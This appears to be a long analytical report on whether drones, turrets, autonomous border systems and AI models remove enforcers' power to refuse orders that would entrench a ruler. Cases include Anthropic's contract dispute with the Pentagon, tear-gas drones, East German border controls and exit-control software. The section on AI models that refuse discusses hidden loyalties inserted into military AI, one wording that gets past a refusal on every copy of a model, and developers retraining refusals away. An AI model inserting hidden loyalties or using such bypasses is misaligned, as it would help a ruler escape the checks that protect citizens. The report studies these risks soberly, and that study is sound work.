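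Spare pilots make refusal even harder. If the city has four pilots in the building and needs two, the drones stay on the ground only if three refuse. In practice, that leaves the commander as the only person who can stop the drones by refusing alone.

### Whether the power moves or disappears

One way to read this example is that the power to refuse has only moved from people on the street to people in the control room, the workshop and the supplier's offices. Roger Berkowitz's remark that drones need people to build, program and maintain them fits this reading. The strongest argument for it is that specialists are hard to replace, so a ruler may be exchanging sixty people he could replace in an afternoon for an engineer he couldn't replace in a year.

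Forethought takes the other view. The AI in its scenario does physical as well as mental work, so if the power to refuse moves to other workers, such as those who repair the drones or write their software, the AI could replace them too. It could even develop new autonomous weapons without human workers who might blow the whistle.

Much of this disagreement is about timing. The first view describes machines that a state can buy now, and the second depends on much more advanced AI, so the first could be right now and the second later. But the first view also assumes that the engineers and firms who hold the power to refuse would use it, and that their refusal would have some effect. Suppliers are a good test of these assumptions because some of them publish limits on what customers may do.

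Skydio, an American company that sells drones to armies and police forces, promised in July 2020 not to put weapons on its drones and to oppose fully autonomous lethal weapons. DroneXL's *Skydio CEO Walks Back A No-Weapons Promise On Decoder* (2026) found the promise still on the company's website in June 2026, when its chief executive, Adam Bry, backed away from the no-weapons part in a podcast interview. He said he had got some things wrong and that it was not Skydio's place to tell the military what it could do. By then the US Army had mounted grenade droppers on Skydio drones. People inside the company had wanted to stop the tests but lost the argument.

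Skydio made the promise when it still sold drones to consumers, so the promise was easy to keep. Bry argues for dropping it on the grounds that responsible buyers obey a supplier's terms while terrorists and hostile states ignore them. DroneXL accepts that this is a real problem, but notes that the same argument would let a defense contractor sell anything. If Bry is right, a supplier's pledge gives the least protection against the rulers most likely to abuse its products.

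The promise also matters outside the army. EFF, a digital rights group, argues that whether American police arm their drones currently depends more on companies' ethics than on any law. Bry was talking about the military, and he did not reject the second half of the pledge. In the Army's grenade tests, a human operator released the weapon.

A refusal aimed at Skydio itself worked better. In October 2024 China sanctioned the company and cut off its only battery supplier, and for months Skydio had to ration customers to one battery per drone. Bry says the company has since solved the problem. So when a state imports its enforcement machines, officials in another country may hold the power to refuse, because they control a part the machines can't fly without.

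### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic went further than Skydio and refused a government it was already supplying. US intelligence and defense agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Defense Department demanded a contract allowing "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

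The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts what followed. On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, who would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk.

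The department argued that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the military fights, and that a private company shouldn't be able to overrule them. This is a serious objection to relying on suppliers as a check, because unelected executives may refuse a lawful order as easily as an unlawful one.

The court record also lets us apply the tracing procedure to a real supplier. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, so it didn't know what Claude was doing on a given day. It could not alter or shut down a model once the department was using it. The two restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders had once suggested that officials would have to call them in real time for an exception. That arrangement would have given the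 company something like a pilot's power to refuse. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policies.

A supplier can do more over a longer period. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes a ruling by a federal appeals court in Washington. The court reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior by training each new version, and that the department can't keep using old versions forever. This is compatible with the California court's finding, because Anthropic could influence what the department would be using a year later even though it could not have stopped an operation on a particular night.

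In one sense, the government could replace Claude almost at once. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, OpenAI announced a deal for the military's classified networks within hours. OpenAI added limits on surveillance after a backlash from the public and its own staff, which suggests that employees and customers can sometimes push a supplier to adopt limits its management wouldn't set on its own.

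Removing Claude took much longer. Breaking Defense reported that the deadline slipped from 27 August to 29 September. Developers would lose the AI agents they had built on Claude if they switched, and Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) quotes the chief information officer of one federal agency as planning to "slow-roll" the removal in the hope of a settlement. This was shirking, like that of a riot officer who stays in the bus, but in an office and on behalf of a supplier. According to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), the BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. That was a little over seven months after the ban, and the department kept using Claude in the meantime.

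The legal outcome is still open because Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws. The California court struck down one designation on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 20 November Morse (2026) argued that the court would probably agree to do so in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

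Bot Mutiny reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in September, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. If she is right, the case could affect the power to refuse mainly by deterring other companies from refusing.

The dispute somewhat supports the view that the power to refuse moves to engineers and firms. Anthropic did refuse, though this harmed it greatly, and replacing it was slow and annoying. But its power to refuse was much weaker than a riot officer's. It could withhold consent to future uses over a period of months, while an uprising can be over in weeks. Anthropic could also sue the government and criticize it in public, which a supplier in a dictatorship could not safely do.

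These events support the other view less, at least for now. Replacing one AI supplier with another still took a lot of human work, and some of the people doing it stalled. More capable AI could shorten the next migration by taking over some of that work.

Buying from several suppliers makes each of them easier to replace. Michael told an audience that the department needed "more than one option, ideally all options," MeriTalk reported. Forethought also wants governments to buy military AI from several independent companies, but because it fears that a single supplier could build hidden loyalties into every machine the army owns. Having several suppliers reduces that risk, but it also makes a government less dependent on any supplier with scruples.

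### AI models that refuse

If suppliers can't stop a particular act, perhaps the model could. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. In the 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI ruled out using them for persecution or mass surveillance. Forethought wants such rules to explicitly prohibit helping with coups, and wants AI systems that do AI research to refuse to insert hidden loyalties into their successors.

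None of this helps if the machine has no such model. A drone that follows a flight path and drops gas on command has no software that could recognize an unlawful order.

If the chain includes a capable model, the questions for human crews apply to it too. Its information comes only from its operators and sensors, so an operator could describe a peaceful crowd as armed or divide an operation into parts that look harmless. It can stop in time, faster than any person. But a government could replace it with a different model, perhaps within hours if it already has one running.

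Copies of a model given the same information will also tend to make the same choice, whereas human officers have different thresholds for refusing. The copies could therefore all refuse at once, which no human force is likely to manage. But someone who finds one wording that gets past the refusal can probably use it on every copy.

The most important objection is that whoever controls the model can retrain it. Developers already adjust models for government customers, often for good reasons. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California notes that Anthropic worked promptly with the government and other firms to fix this, and nobody suggested that the refusals were deliberate. A public health agency has good reason to ask about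 dangerous diseases, but the case shows that a supplier can remove a refusal when a customer complains about it.

Armies have a strong reason to complain about refusals, since a model that wrongly refuses in battle could get soldiers killed. In upholding the designation of Anthropic, the appeals court's majority cited the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly," as quoted in the New York Post's *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reports that the Defense Department has begun deploying frontier models tuned for military use. Such tuning doesn't necessarily stop a model from refusing to help with a coup, but outsiders will find it hard to check whether it has.

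Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed safeguards, but replies that one person acting alone can't remove some of them, such as technically enforced terms of service and government oversight. Safeguards might also keep a clear opportunity to seize power from arising, and some leaders would only think of doing so if they saw one. This seems right for democracies where courts and legislatures still work, but the safeguards offer little protection against a ruler who already controls the developer.

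Retraining is itself a task that an observer can trace. For now it takes engineers with access to the model's weights, the numbers, set by training, that determine how it behaves. These engineers would probably know that they were removing a rule against helping with a coup, they would have days or weeks to object, and few other people could do the job. That gives them more power to refuse than a drone pilot has, until AI systems can do the retraining too. Observers can't expect the model to protect its own refusal, because Anthropic's constitution also asks Claude not to undermine its developer's ability to correct and retrain it. There is a good safety reason for this, since otherwise nobody could fix a model whose values had turned out wrong.

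An observer therefore needs to know whether the state can change the model without anyone outside the government taking part. If it can, the model's refusal shouldn't count as a check, and the list should instead include the engineers who could remove that refusal.

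## Riot control and crowd dispersal

To clear a crowd from a street, police watch it, warn it, block streets to contain it, drive people away and arrest some of them. Machines now do much of the watching and some of the warning, and several governments have used them to gas crowds, but arrests still require officers.

### Watching, warning and blocking

Watching is the most automated step. American police increasingly send "drones as first responders" to emergency calls, so that a camera arrives before an officer. The drone may fly itself from a launchpad to the address, so one operator can handle several at once. Because federal rules normally require a pilot to keep a drone in sight, a department needs a waiver to run such a program. EFF (2026) reports that over 1,000 public safety agencies received one between April 2025, when the aviation regulator simplified the process, and February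 2026. The regulator had granted 976 in the previous seven years.

These waivers are better evidence of interest than of use. Some went to fire departments, and some of the agencies haven't launched a program yet. In Chula Vista, California, many flights were for low-risk calls, such as complaints about loud music. But a drone that can cross a city without a pilot on the spot can also be sent to a demonstration, and EFF (2025) mentions tear gas as a possible payload. A city with launchpads therefore already has part of what it would need to tear-gas a crowd remotely, even if it built them for other purposes.

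Warning a crowd takes little more than a loudspeaker. The Russian state outlet RT (2026), citing *Le Parisien*, reported in November that the Paris police had fitted loudspeakers to their drones.

China's robot traffic police mostly give warnings too. On 1 May 2026, the Hangzhou police put 15 wheeled robots on duty at busy intersections and around the West Lake. When a robot detects a rider over the stop line, it asks the rider to move back, according to People's Daily Online's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026). If three reminders don't work, it sends a record to a police center. A person there decides what to do next, because Chinese law gives coercive powers to officers and not to equipment, Popa writes in *China’s robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you* (2026). The robots can't detain anyone and don't carry guns, according to Reuters' *China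 puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026).

By late June the squad had given more than 25,000 warnings in 647.7 hours of service. That is about 43 hours per robot in eight weeks, or roughly five of the eight-to-nine-hour days Popa describes. Unless the count is incomplete, the robots spent most of those eight weeks off the street. A crowd could ignore them and walk past, and a local police commander said they free officers for accidents and emergencies, so they count as assistance.

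Chinese companies also sell more relevant equipment. *Robotic dog plays officer* (Zhao, 2026) describes drones at a September 2026 police technology fair that take off, patrol and land by themselves. Their advertised uses include crowd monitoring and emergency warnings. The ground robots on show did dangerous work with little connection to crowds, such as detecting toxic gas and retrieving a bomb. Delegates from Zimbabwe, Uzbekistan and Burkina Faso attended, but the fair only shows what police forces could buy.

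Police can block a street without AI. A row of concrete blocks works without anyone's cooperation until people start climbing over it, and then officers have to defend it. Drones can help them do so. Middle East Eye's *Drones over Gaza* (2018) quotes an Israeli police spokesman describing the use of drones to drop gas on areas that police wanted to keep protesters out of. In February 2024, at a barrier on the border between Punjab and Haryana, drones fired tear gas at Indian farmers who were trying to march to Delhi. *India Clamps Down on Dissent with Drones* (Chandran, 2024) includes a photograph of a man there aiming a slingshot at a drone.

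### Tear gas from drones

Tear gas is a less-lethal weapon, meant to hurt or disable rather than kill. In March 2018 a Lebanese television channel filmed an Israeli drone using it on protesters in Gaza, and by May the Israeli military was using such drones heavily there and in the West Bank. Middle East Eye identified three types of drone. One carried nine light cartridges, another sprayed gas directly, and the third, the most common by mid-May, dropped rubber grenades with metal tops.

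The third type was fairly crude. James Bevan of Conflict Armament Research, a group that traces weapons, thought someone pulled the pins by hand while loading the grenades into a rack, and that the rack opened once the drone was over the chosen spot. Islamic State had used a similar mechanism in Iraq and Syria. None of this requires AI. The drone is remote-controlled, so both the pilot and the person who loads it could refuse.

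In Gaza, drones let Israeli soldiers reach protesters much farther away with tear gas, which they had previously fired from vehicles on their own side of the border fence. The soldiers rarely crossed the fence, so the drones did not replace a line of riot police. The drones took away little of the soldiers' power to refuse, because the soldiers had never stood close to the crowd and the protesters had little hope of winning over a foreign army.

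The later uses inside Israel are more relevant to entrenchment. *Lethal in Disguise 2* (2022), a survey of crowd-control weapons by Physicians for Human Rights and INCLO, a network of civil liberties groups, dates the first use of gas-dropping drones against Israeli citizens to January 2022, at a protest over the dispossession of Bedouin in the Negev. That spring, police also used them on worshippers at the al-Aqsa mosque compound in Jerusalem. Sponge-tipped bullets and "skunk water", a foul-smelling liquid, had earlier spread from the occupied territories into Israel in the same way. Machines that a state uses only on outsiders are therefore worth watching, because the state may later use them on its own citizens, as Israel did with these drones after about four years.

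A recent example is Albania, where protests over a resort development linked to Jared Kushner's investment firm began in late May 2026 and grew into demands that Prime Minister Edi Rama resign. Thousands marched in the capital, Tirana, on 28 November. ABC News' *Clashes erupt in Albania's capital* (2026) reports that the march began peacefully, but small masked groups later smashed ministry windows, and police used tear gas and water cannon against people throwing rocks and Molotov cocktails. Police also dropped tear gas from drones, for the first time in Albania according to Sula's *À Tirana, des drones largueurs de gaz lacrymogène pour réprimer la contestation* (2026).

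A day later, the Ukrainian news agency UNN (2026) could cite only social media videos, with no official confirmation. Gazeta Shqip's *Teknologji izraelite për hedhjen e gazit lotsjellës ndaj protestuesve?* also shows part of a drone that came down during the protest, with the name SPECRYS on its circuit board. INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights had named SPECRYS as the Israeli company that makes the release mechanism for Israel's gas drones. The newspaper asked when the police had bought the system, under what contract, and who may authorize dropping gas on a crowd. In March, the People's Advocate of Albania (2026), the country's ombudsman, had already complained that the police lacked protocols for using tear gas.

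The drones in Tirana assisted officers rather than replacing them, as police also used water cannon and ordinary gas grenades at the same protest. The gas did not end the protest quickly. 24 Orë's on-scene report, *Tymi mbulon sheshin “Skënderbej”, policia hedh gaz lotsjellës nga dronët* (2026), places protesters in the main square at 5 p.m., and OBCT's *Protests in Albania, Tirana is burning* (2026) counts two violent demonstrations that weekend.

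Elsewhere, police still do most of this work at close range. Indonesian officers beat protesters and used water cannon and gas grenades during mass demonstrations in 2025 (Amnesty International, *Indonesia*, 2025). In Delhi in July 2026, police used pellet-firing shotguns and gas launchers on a march (Amnesty International, *India*, 2026). Human Rights Watch (2026) verified videos of Indian officers using batons and tear gas on protesters or throwing stones at them. Indian police evidently still needed such officers two years after using drones against the farmers.

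### Turrets in the West Bank

In September 2022 the Israeli army installed a remote-controlled turret over a checkpoint in Hebron. It placed two more on a guard tower above the Al-Arub refugee camp. The turrets can fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. The army told Haaretz, as quoted by Vice, that it was not considering remote-controlled live fire.

Smart Shooter, which makes the turrets, says a person always chooses the target and the ammunition. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank* (2022), a soldier inside the tower can lock the weapon onto a particular part of someone's body, and it fires only after software has allowed for wind, distance and speed.

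The soldier can still refuse by not choosing a target. With an ordinary rifle, she could also shirk quietly by aiming high, but when software does the aiming, a miss is much harder to explain. The army also says the system improves supervision of its soldiers, which would make shirking riskier. A machine can therefore remove a soldier's easiest way of refusing even if she still decides on every shot.

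Soldiers have continued to enter Al-Arub even with the turrets in place. A student there described clashes almost every night in which soldiers stormed the camp while the gun fired gas up and down the hill.

### Why arrest is harder to automate

To disperse a crowd, a machine only has to make a place unbearable enough that people leave. It doesn't have to identify anyone or aim precisely, since a gas canister that lands ten meters off target still works.

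To arrest a particular person in a crowd, someone must find her among thousands, get past the people around her, hold her while she struggles, search her and take her to a vehicle. A robot strong enough to do this could easily break her arm or crush a bystander. A brutal government might not mind the injuries, but it needs her alive if it wants to question her or put her on trial. Even a drone that incapacitates her leaves most of the arrest undone. CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters* (2026) reports that schools in three American states are getting drones, some with pepper spray, to find and deter gunmen, but a person still has to handcuff the gunman.

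At a Tirana protest on 19 October 2026, police took 50 people into custody, 18 of them minors, according to the ombudsman's findings in *Pretendime për dhunë dhe shkelje të procedurave* (2026). Officers had to handle each of these people in person.

A state can avoid much of this difficulty by waiting to arrest people until after the protest. One civil liberties expert told INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights that police regularly flew drones in large cities and that people were detained several days after a rally. The expert suspected facial recognition but could not confirm it. If police can identify an organizer from the air, a few officers can arrest her at home later. Those officers don't have to face the crowd, and the government can choose ones it trusts. Cameras could therefore do more than an arrest robot to protect a ruler from police who sympathize with the protesters.

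### What limits the machines

Small drones can typically fly for about half an hour, less with a heavy load, and a drone carrying nine cartridges soon has to reload. Suppose police want to drop one cartridge into a large square every ten seconds for an hour. They need 360 cartridges, or 40 flights. If each flight takes 15 minutes, including reloading and a fresh battery, ten drones are enough. If each reload takes one person five minutes, 40 reloads take 200 minutes of work, so the ground crew needs at least four people.

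Apart from the nine cartridges, these figures are assumptions, but they suggest that neither flight time nor the need for ten drones will stop a state with money. The four loaders are a more interesting limit because they could refuse, at least until someone builds a launchpad that reloads the drones automatically.

Wind is harder to overcome, because it can carry gas away from the crowd or back toward the police. Middle East Eye found that canisters dropped from high up were less accurate and more likely to cause head injuries, but a drone that flies lower is easier to hit with a stone. Drones can also crash. In October 2026, one that was watching a protest in Tirana fell onto a boulevard, and police had to rush closer to the crowd to keep protesters from taking it (Gashi, 2026, *Rrëzohet droni i policisë*).

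Protesters with the right equipment could also jam the radio link that a remote-controlled drone depends on. Police might respond by switching to autonomous drones that can finish a flight without the link, and pilots would then lose the power to refuse.

The most serious limit is that people come back. Gas clears in minutes and a drone cannot occupy a street. The protests at the Gaza fence recurred weekly, and the Albanian ones have continued for about six months. After a square empties, officers must for now hold it in person, where protesters can talk to them. A state could instead gas the square whenever people gathered, but that would also gas the shops and ministries around it.

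### Does distance make force easier to use?

INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights argue that police need to judge a complicated scene, and that a remote operator sees less of it and gets little feedback on the effects of the force used. Protesters also have no officer to speak to, so calming the situation may become impossible. Some events in Gaza fit this argument. A drone gassed a communal tent full of women and children about 500 meters from the border, and a UN commission found that another had dropped gas on a clearly marked field hospital. In Al-Arub, residents say the turrets fire without warning and have repeatedly drenched the camp in gas.

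Smart Shooter and the Israeli army reply that distance protects soldiers and that better aim lets them avoid bystanders and hit less sensitive parts of the body. Paul Scharre, a former US Army sniper who now works at a think tank, agrees that machines could reduce violence because they have no emotions and aim better, but he worries about the lack of international rules. A pilot in an office has less reason to panic than an officer who has just seen a Molotov cocktail land beside him. The beatings in Indonesia and Delhi also show that officers at close range often act without restraint.

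Gaza is a poor test of either claim. The Israeli military also fired live ammunition at the protests, so its use of gas may reflect its orders more than any effect of drones. A better test, which neither side offers, would compare injuries at similar protests policed by the same force with and without drones.

Both could be right, because distance might lead police to use milder force but use it more often. If drones halved the injuries at each gassed protest but police gassed three times as many protests, total injuries would rise by half.

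Operating a turret from a distance protects an officer from rocks, but it also prevents protesters from talking to him. The turret could help keep a ruler in power even if it never seriously injured anyone, so proof that it is humane should not reassure an observer worried about entrenchment.

### A threshold for replacement

In this report, a state has replaced its riot police when it can disperse a crowd large enough to threaten the ruler, and seize its organizers, with no officer close enough for the crowd to persuade. In many capitals, a crowd that size would be tens of thousands of people.

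The state needs to be able both to disperse a crowd and to seize its organizers, because organizers who remain free can call people out again the next day, and a crowd may stay even after its organizers are gone. Whether an enforcer is close enough to the crowd to be persuaded by it is a matter of degree. A drone pilot with a good camera might recognize a neighbor, but the neighbor can't speak to her and doesn't know she is watching.

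Some people could still refuse after a state crossed this threshold, including the pilots, the loaders and the officers who make the dawn arrests. But the government could vet a group this small, and the crowd would have almost no way to influence them.

| Step | Most advanced use so far | What still brings officers close |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | Supervised drones that launch and fly themselves | Recovering crashed drones |
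| Warning | Traffic robots that give reminders on their own | People who ignore the warning |
| Blocking | Remote-controlled gas drones in support of barriers | Defending barriers and holding cleared ground |
| Dispersing | Remote-controlled gas drones and turrets | Crowds that outlast the gas or return |
| Arresting | None | The whole task, unless police wait and make arrests at home |

None of the operations described here came close to the threshold. In Tirana the drones were a small addition to a large human force, and that force still didn't stop the protests.

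However, one half of the threshold is closer than the other. A state with good surveillance and a few dozen trusted officers may already be able to seize organizers away from the crowd, but no state has shown that it can clear a large area with machines and keep it clear for days. That depends more on batteries, reloading and the number of drones than on better AI, so a rich government might manage it sooner than forecasts about robot soldiers suggest. The clearest sign would be a large protest that stays dispersed for several days without a line of officers in the streets.

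## Border guards and exit control

People who can't change their government by protesting can sometimes leave the country instead, if the border guards let them. Controls that keep citizens in affect a ruler's hold on power much more directly than controls that keep foreigners out, because emigrants take their labor and taxes with them, and opponents who leave can organize where the ruler's police can't reach them.

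East Germany is the best-documented case. Dietmar Schultke estimates in the German journal APuZ (1997) that 2.68 million people moved to West Germany between 1949 and August 1961, when East Germany built the Berlin Wall. Departures fell from 343,105 in 1959 and 1960 combined to 84,508 in 1963 and 1964 combined, and more than two-thirds of those who left in the later period had official permission.

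The government issued these permits partly to reunite families and partly to get rid of its most critical citizens. Of the roughly 616,000 people who left between 1961 and 1988, some 382,000 had permits and nearly 30,000 were prisoners whose freedom West Germany had bought. Only about 40,000 got out through the border fortifications. East Germany evidently didn't need to keep everyone in, as long as it could choose who left. An observer who sees many people leaving a country therefore can't assume that everyone is free to leave.

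### Guards who ran away

About 50,000 border troops guarded East Germany's western frontier in the 1970s and 1980s, and most soldiers in the companies posted directly on the border were conscripts. Defecting was easier for guards than for most civilians because they worked within a short run of the West. BBC News' *Scale of East German exodus revealed* (2001) reports research in the secret police archives which found that around 2,500 guards reached the West and 5,500 were caught. The captured guards went to prison for five years on average, compared with one or two years for civilians.

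The Wall at first made desertion worse. The Stasi, the secret police, counted 293 deserters from the border command in 1961, according to a report in the online archive Stasi-Mediathek. Of these, 135 left before construction began on 13 August and 158 afterwards. The second period was much shorter, so the daily rate nearly doubled. Fifty of the 158 had joined on or after 1 August. The Stasi blamed this partly on rushing inexperienced young men to the border before vetting them all.

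The state preferred recruits with few or no relatives in the West, and it made it very hard for guards to trust each other. Guards patrolled in pairs, and Schultke writes in APuZ that officers announced the pairs only an hour before duty and kept friends apart. According to The Wall Museum, superiors also tried to make sure one man in each pair was above reproach, though this didn't work very well in groups of only nine soldiers.

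About one soldier in ten was a Stasi informer, so a guard who sounded out five random comrades about escaping would have had about a 41 percent chance of telling at least one informer. The state also replaced about a third of each company every six months, and later rotated soldiers every four months, so friendships had little time to form.

Guards could still act alone. Time describes a 19-year-old corporal who grabbed his partner's carbine, pulled out its firing mechanism and climbed into West Berlin while the other man watched. But successful desertions became rare. MfS figures from the late 1970s show eight desertions by border troops in one reporting period and ten in the previous one. Another MfS report lists 14 for 1986. Four of these men fled in pairs and ten acted alone. Of those ten, six disabled or threatened their partner or companion, and three tricked the soldier in charge of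 their post.

These figures suggest that a state can take away much of its guards' power to refuse without replacing any of them. They don't show that the guards had become loyal, because a soldier who aimed wide or looked the other way would not be counted as a deserter. The Stasi complained in the mid-1980s that some conscripts were unwilling to use their weapons. East Germany also needed many informers for this control, and officers to manage them. Software that tracks guards' movements, messages and shooting could reduce the number of people needed. An observer can look for this by checking whether any of a border force's cameras are there to watch the guards.

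### Spring guns

From about 1970, East Germany also used a spring gun, the SM-70, that could kill without a guard's decision. It was mounted on the border fence, and when someone disturbed its trigger wire, it set off 110 grams of TNT and fired about 80 steel splinters along the fence. By the early 1980s there were about 60,000 of them. They faced East German territory, according to the Stasi-Mediathek, so their targets were people trying to leave.

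The SM-70 spring gun was an autonomous weapon, although it had no computer. It fired when someone touched the wire, so no guard had the chance to aim high on purpose. The people who could still refuse were the workers who made it and the soldiers who installed and maintained it, and none of them knew who would touch the wire or when. A single factory near Dessau made the devices, and the Stasi monitored it, according to the Stasi-Mediathek.

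An East German army study of 4,956 escape attempts between January 1974 and November 1979 gives some idea of how effective spring guns were. They stopped 43 people, and only 12 got past them. These figures leave out everyone who stayed home or chose another route because of the guns. But police arrested about 80 percent of the would-be escapers in the outer restricted zone, before they reached the fence.

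Much of the border enforcement happened even further inland. Border troops made only 27 percent of the arrests of fugitives that Schultke reports for 1988, and ordinary and transport police made most of the rest. About two million people also kept the registers that residents and visitors had to sign at every apartment building, hostel and campsite. The government could automate part of the fence, but it still needed much of the population to cooperate in catching people before they reached it.

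East Germany denied that the spring guns existed. In March 1976 Michael Gartenschläger, a former political prisoner living in the West, took one off the fence to prove they did. A Stasi squad shot him dead a month later when he went back for another. In October 1983 the East German leader, Erich Honecker, announced that the state would remove the guns, and by the end of 1984 they were gone. Chronik der Mauer, a German history site, attributes the removal to a UN weapons convention that was about to take effect for East Germany. Schultke also credits international pressure and, indirectly, West German loans.

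Outsiders made a dictatorship give up an autonomous weapon and go back to relying on guards, dogs and electric alarm fences. The border remained almost impassable, which probably made the concession easier. A ruler who depended on the machines, or who didn't need foreign money, would have had more reason to keep them.

### The officers who opened the gates

By the autumn of 1989, East Germans were leaving through other countries. In August a Hungarian lieutenant colonel, Arpad Bella, let hundreds of them cross into Austria, according to The German Times. From 1 November East Germans could again travel to Czechoslovakia without a visa, and Chronik der Mauer records that crowds went to the West German embassy in Prague.

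On the evening of 9 November, the commanders at the Berlin crossings learned from television that the border was supposed to be open. They had no orders about it, according to Orte der Einheit's *The Site Where the Wall Opened up*. Harald Jäger, who was in charge of passport control at the Bornholmer Strasse crossing, asked his superiors for instructions. By 11:30 p.m. he and his colleagues faced more than 20,000 people chanting for the gate to open, and he feared a stampede or a bloodbath, The Independent reports. He opened the gate, and other crossings then did the same, according to The Local's *The guard who opened the Berlin Wall* (2014).

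Accounts differ on whether this was disobedience. The American radio station KALW (2014) describes Jäger as defying orders, while The Local and The Independent emphasize that he had no clear orders. He had standing instructions to control the crossing, but nobody had told him how to apply them to a crowd that had just heard on television that it could leave. Jäger gives the credit to the crowd.

Jäger was also a Stasi officer, not a reluctant conscript. The men who checked passports wore border troops' uniforms, but the Stasi had chosen them for their ideological firmness. Vetting therefore has limits. A man picked because he would stop any individual traveler may still refuse to start a massacre, particularly when he suspects his leaders have already given up.

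The opening was one of several causes of the regime's collapse. People had been leaving through neighboring countries for months, and tens of thousands had been demonstrating. But the opening shows that a person at a gate can decide to open it when orders don't arrive. An automatic gate programmed to stay shut until it received an instruction would have stayed shut that night. The crowd might have broken it down anyway, or people might have been crushed against it, but nobody on the spot could have decided to let them through.

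### Guns and towers at modern borders

Modern border machines vary mainly in how much they do after they detect someone. South Korea's SGR-A1 can do the most. Samsung Techwin introduced this fixed sentry gun in 2006 and built it for the demilitarized zone between the two Koreas. It has a machine gun, cameras, software that picks out and tracks people, and a microphone and speaker for demanding a password.

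People have argued ever since about whether the gun can fire by itself. A Samsung engineer said in 2007 that a human should make the final decision to shoot, but that the gun had an automatic mode in which it could make the decision. In 2010 a company spokesman said the gun could not fire automatically at what it detected. They may have been talking about different versions, or the company may have removed or disabled the mode. An observer couldn't settle the question from a photograph because, as with drones, the difference may be only in the software.

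South Korea's sentry gun faces North Korea, so it has almost no effect on who governs South Korea. Its task is also unusually easy because almost nobody has a legitimate reason to walk where it stands, so the software doesn't have to distinguish fugitives from farmers. East Germany created similar conditions by closing a border strip up to about five kilometers deep to ordinary citizens. A government that wanted sentry guns to keep its people in would probably have to do the same, and villagers would notice when they lost access to their fields.

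From about 2008, Israeli soldiers in control rooms watched the Gaza fence on screens and, with a commander's approval, could remotely fire machine guns in towers along it. The soldiers could still refuse to fire each shot, but a small number of them controlled a long stretch of border.

On 7 October 2023, Hamas drones dropped explosives on the towers and their communications equipment. Fighters broke through the fence in dozens of places and overran the base at Nahal Oz, where many of the soldiers who monitored the fence worked. Israeli officials later said confidence in the technology had encouraged commanders to keep fewer troops nearby. For months, some soldiers watching the screens had reported suspicious training in Gaza, but their superiors had dismissed the warnings.

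The attack gives rulers a reason to be careful about replacing border guards with machines. It was a military assault in which no one was refusing orders, and families trying to flee a dictatorship won't have armed drones. But a line of guards usually fails one post at a time, whereas a remote-controlled system can fail along its whole length if someone cuts its communication links. A cautious ruler may therefore keep human guards in reserve, who would keep some power to refuse.

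The autonomous surveillance towers on the US border with Mexico don't use force. Radar and cameras scan the area, software classifies moving objects as people, vehicles or animals, and the system alerts Border Patrol agents. Anduril, which makes many of the towers, announced its 300th in September 2024 and said its towers covered about 30 percent of the southern land border. In July 2025 Congress passed a law providing about $6.2 billion for border technology, including other equipment such as cargo scanners. The law forbids spending this money on towers that the border agency hasn't tested and accepted as autonomous.

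Under that law, an "autonomous" system must be able to detect, identify and track things and adjust its own operation without continuous human control, but it doesn't have to stop anyone. Agents still drive out to the person, and they can still arrive late, although a record of the alert makes this harder to hide. The towers mainly help agents keep people out. They would matter more for entrenchment in a country that was stopping its citizens from leaving, where the same equipment could show guards exactly where to go.

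### Exit control by software

Airport passengers already have to pass a passport check to reach the plane, and the airline checks their documents too. A state can therefore keep someone in without guns or watchtowers, by making just one of these checks fail.

A government can stop a person from leaving by canceling their passport or refusing to renew it. Belarus used a version of this against exiles. In September 2023 it stopped its consulates from issuing new passports, so that citizens abroad would have to return home for one or eventually live without valid papers. An exit ban leaves the passport valid but puts the person's name on a list that border officers check. A biometric gate can apply the list by itself. It compares the traveler's face with the passport photograph, looks up the name and opens only if the name is not on the list.

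Russia's draft register shows how far a state can automate the decision about who may leave. Hundreds of thousands of people left Russia after President Vladimir Putin ordered a partial mobilization in September 2022. In April 2023, Russia adopted a law creating an online register of draft summonses. A summons counts as served seven days after it appears there, even if the man never checks the register. The law then automatically bars him from leaving the country until he reports to the draft office. If he still hasn't reported after 20 days, he can also lose the right to drive or take out a loan. By autumn 2025, draft offices in Moscow and several other regions were using the register.

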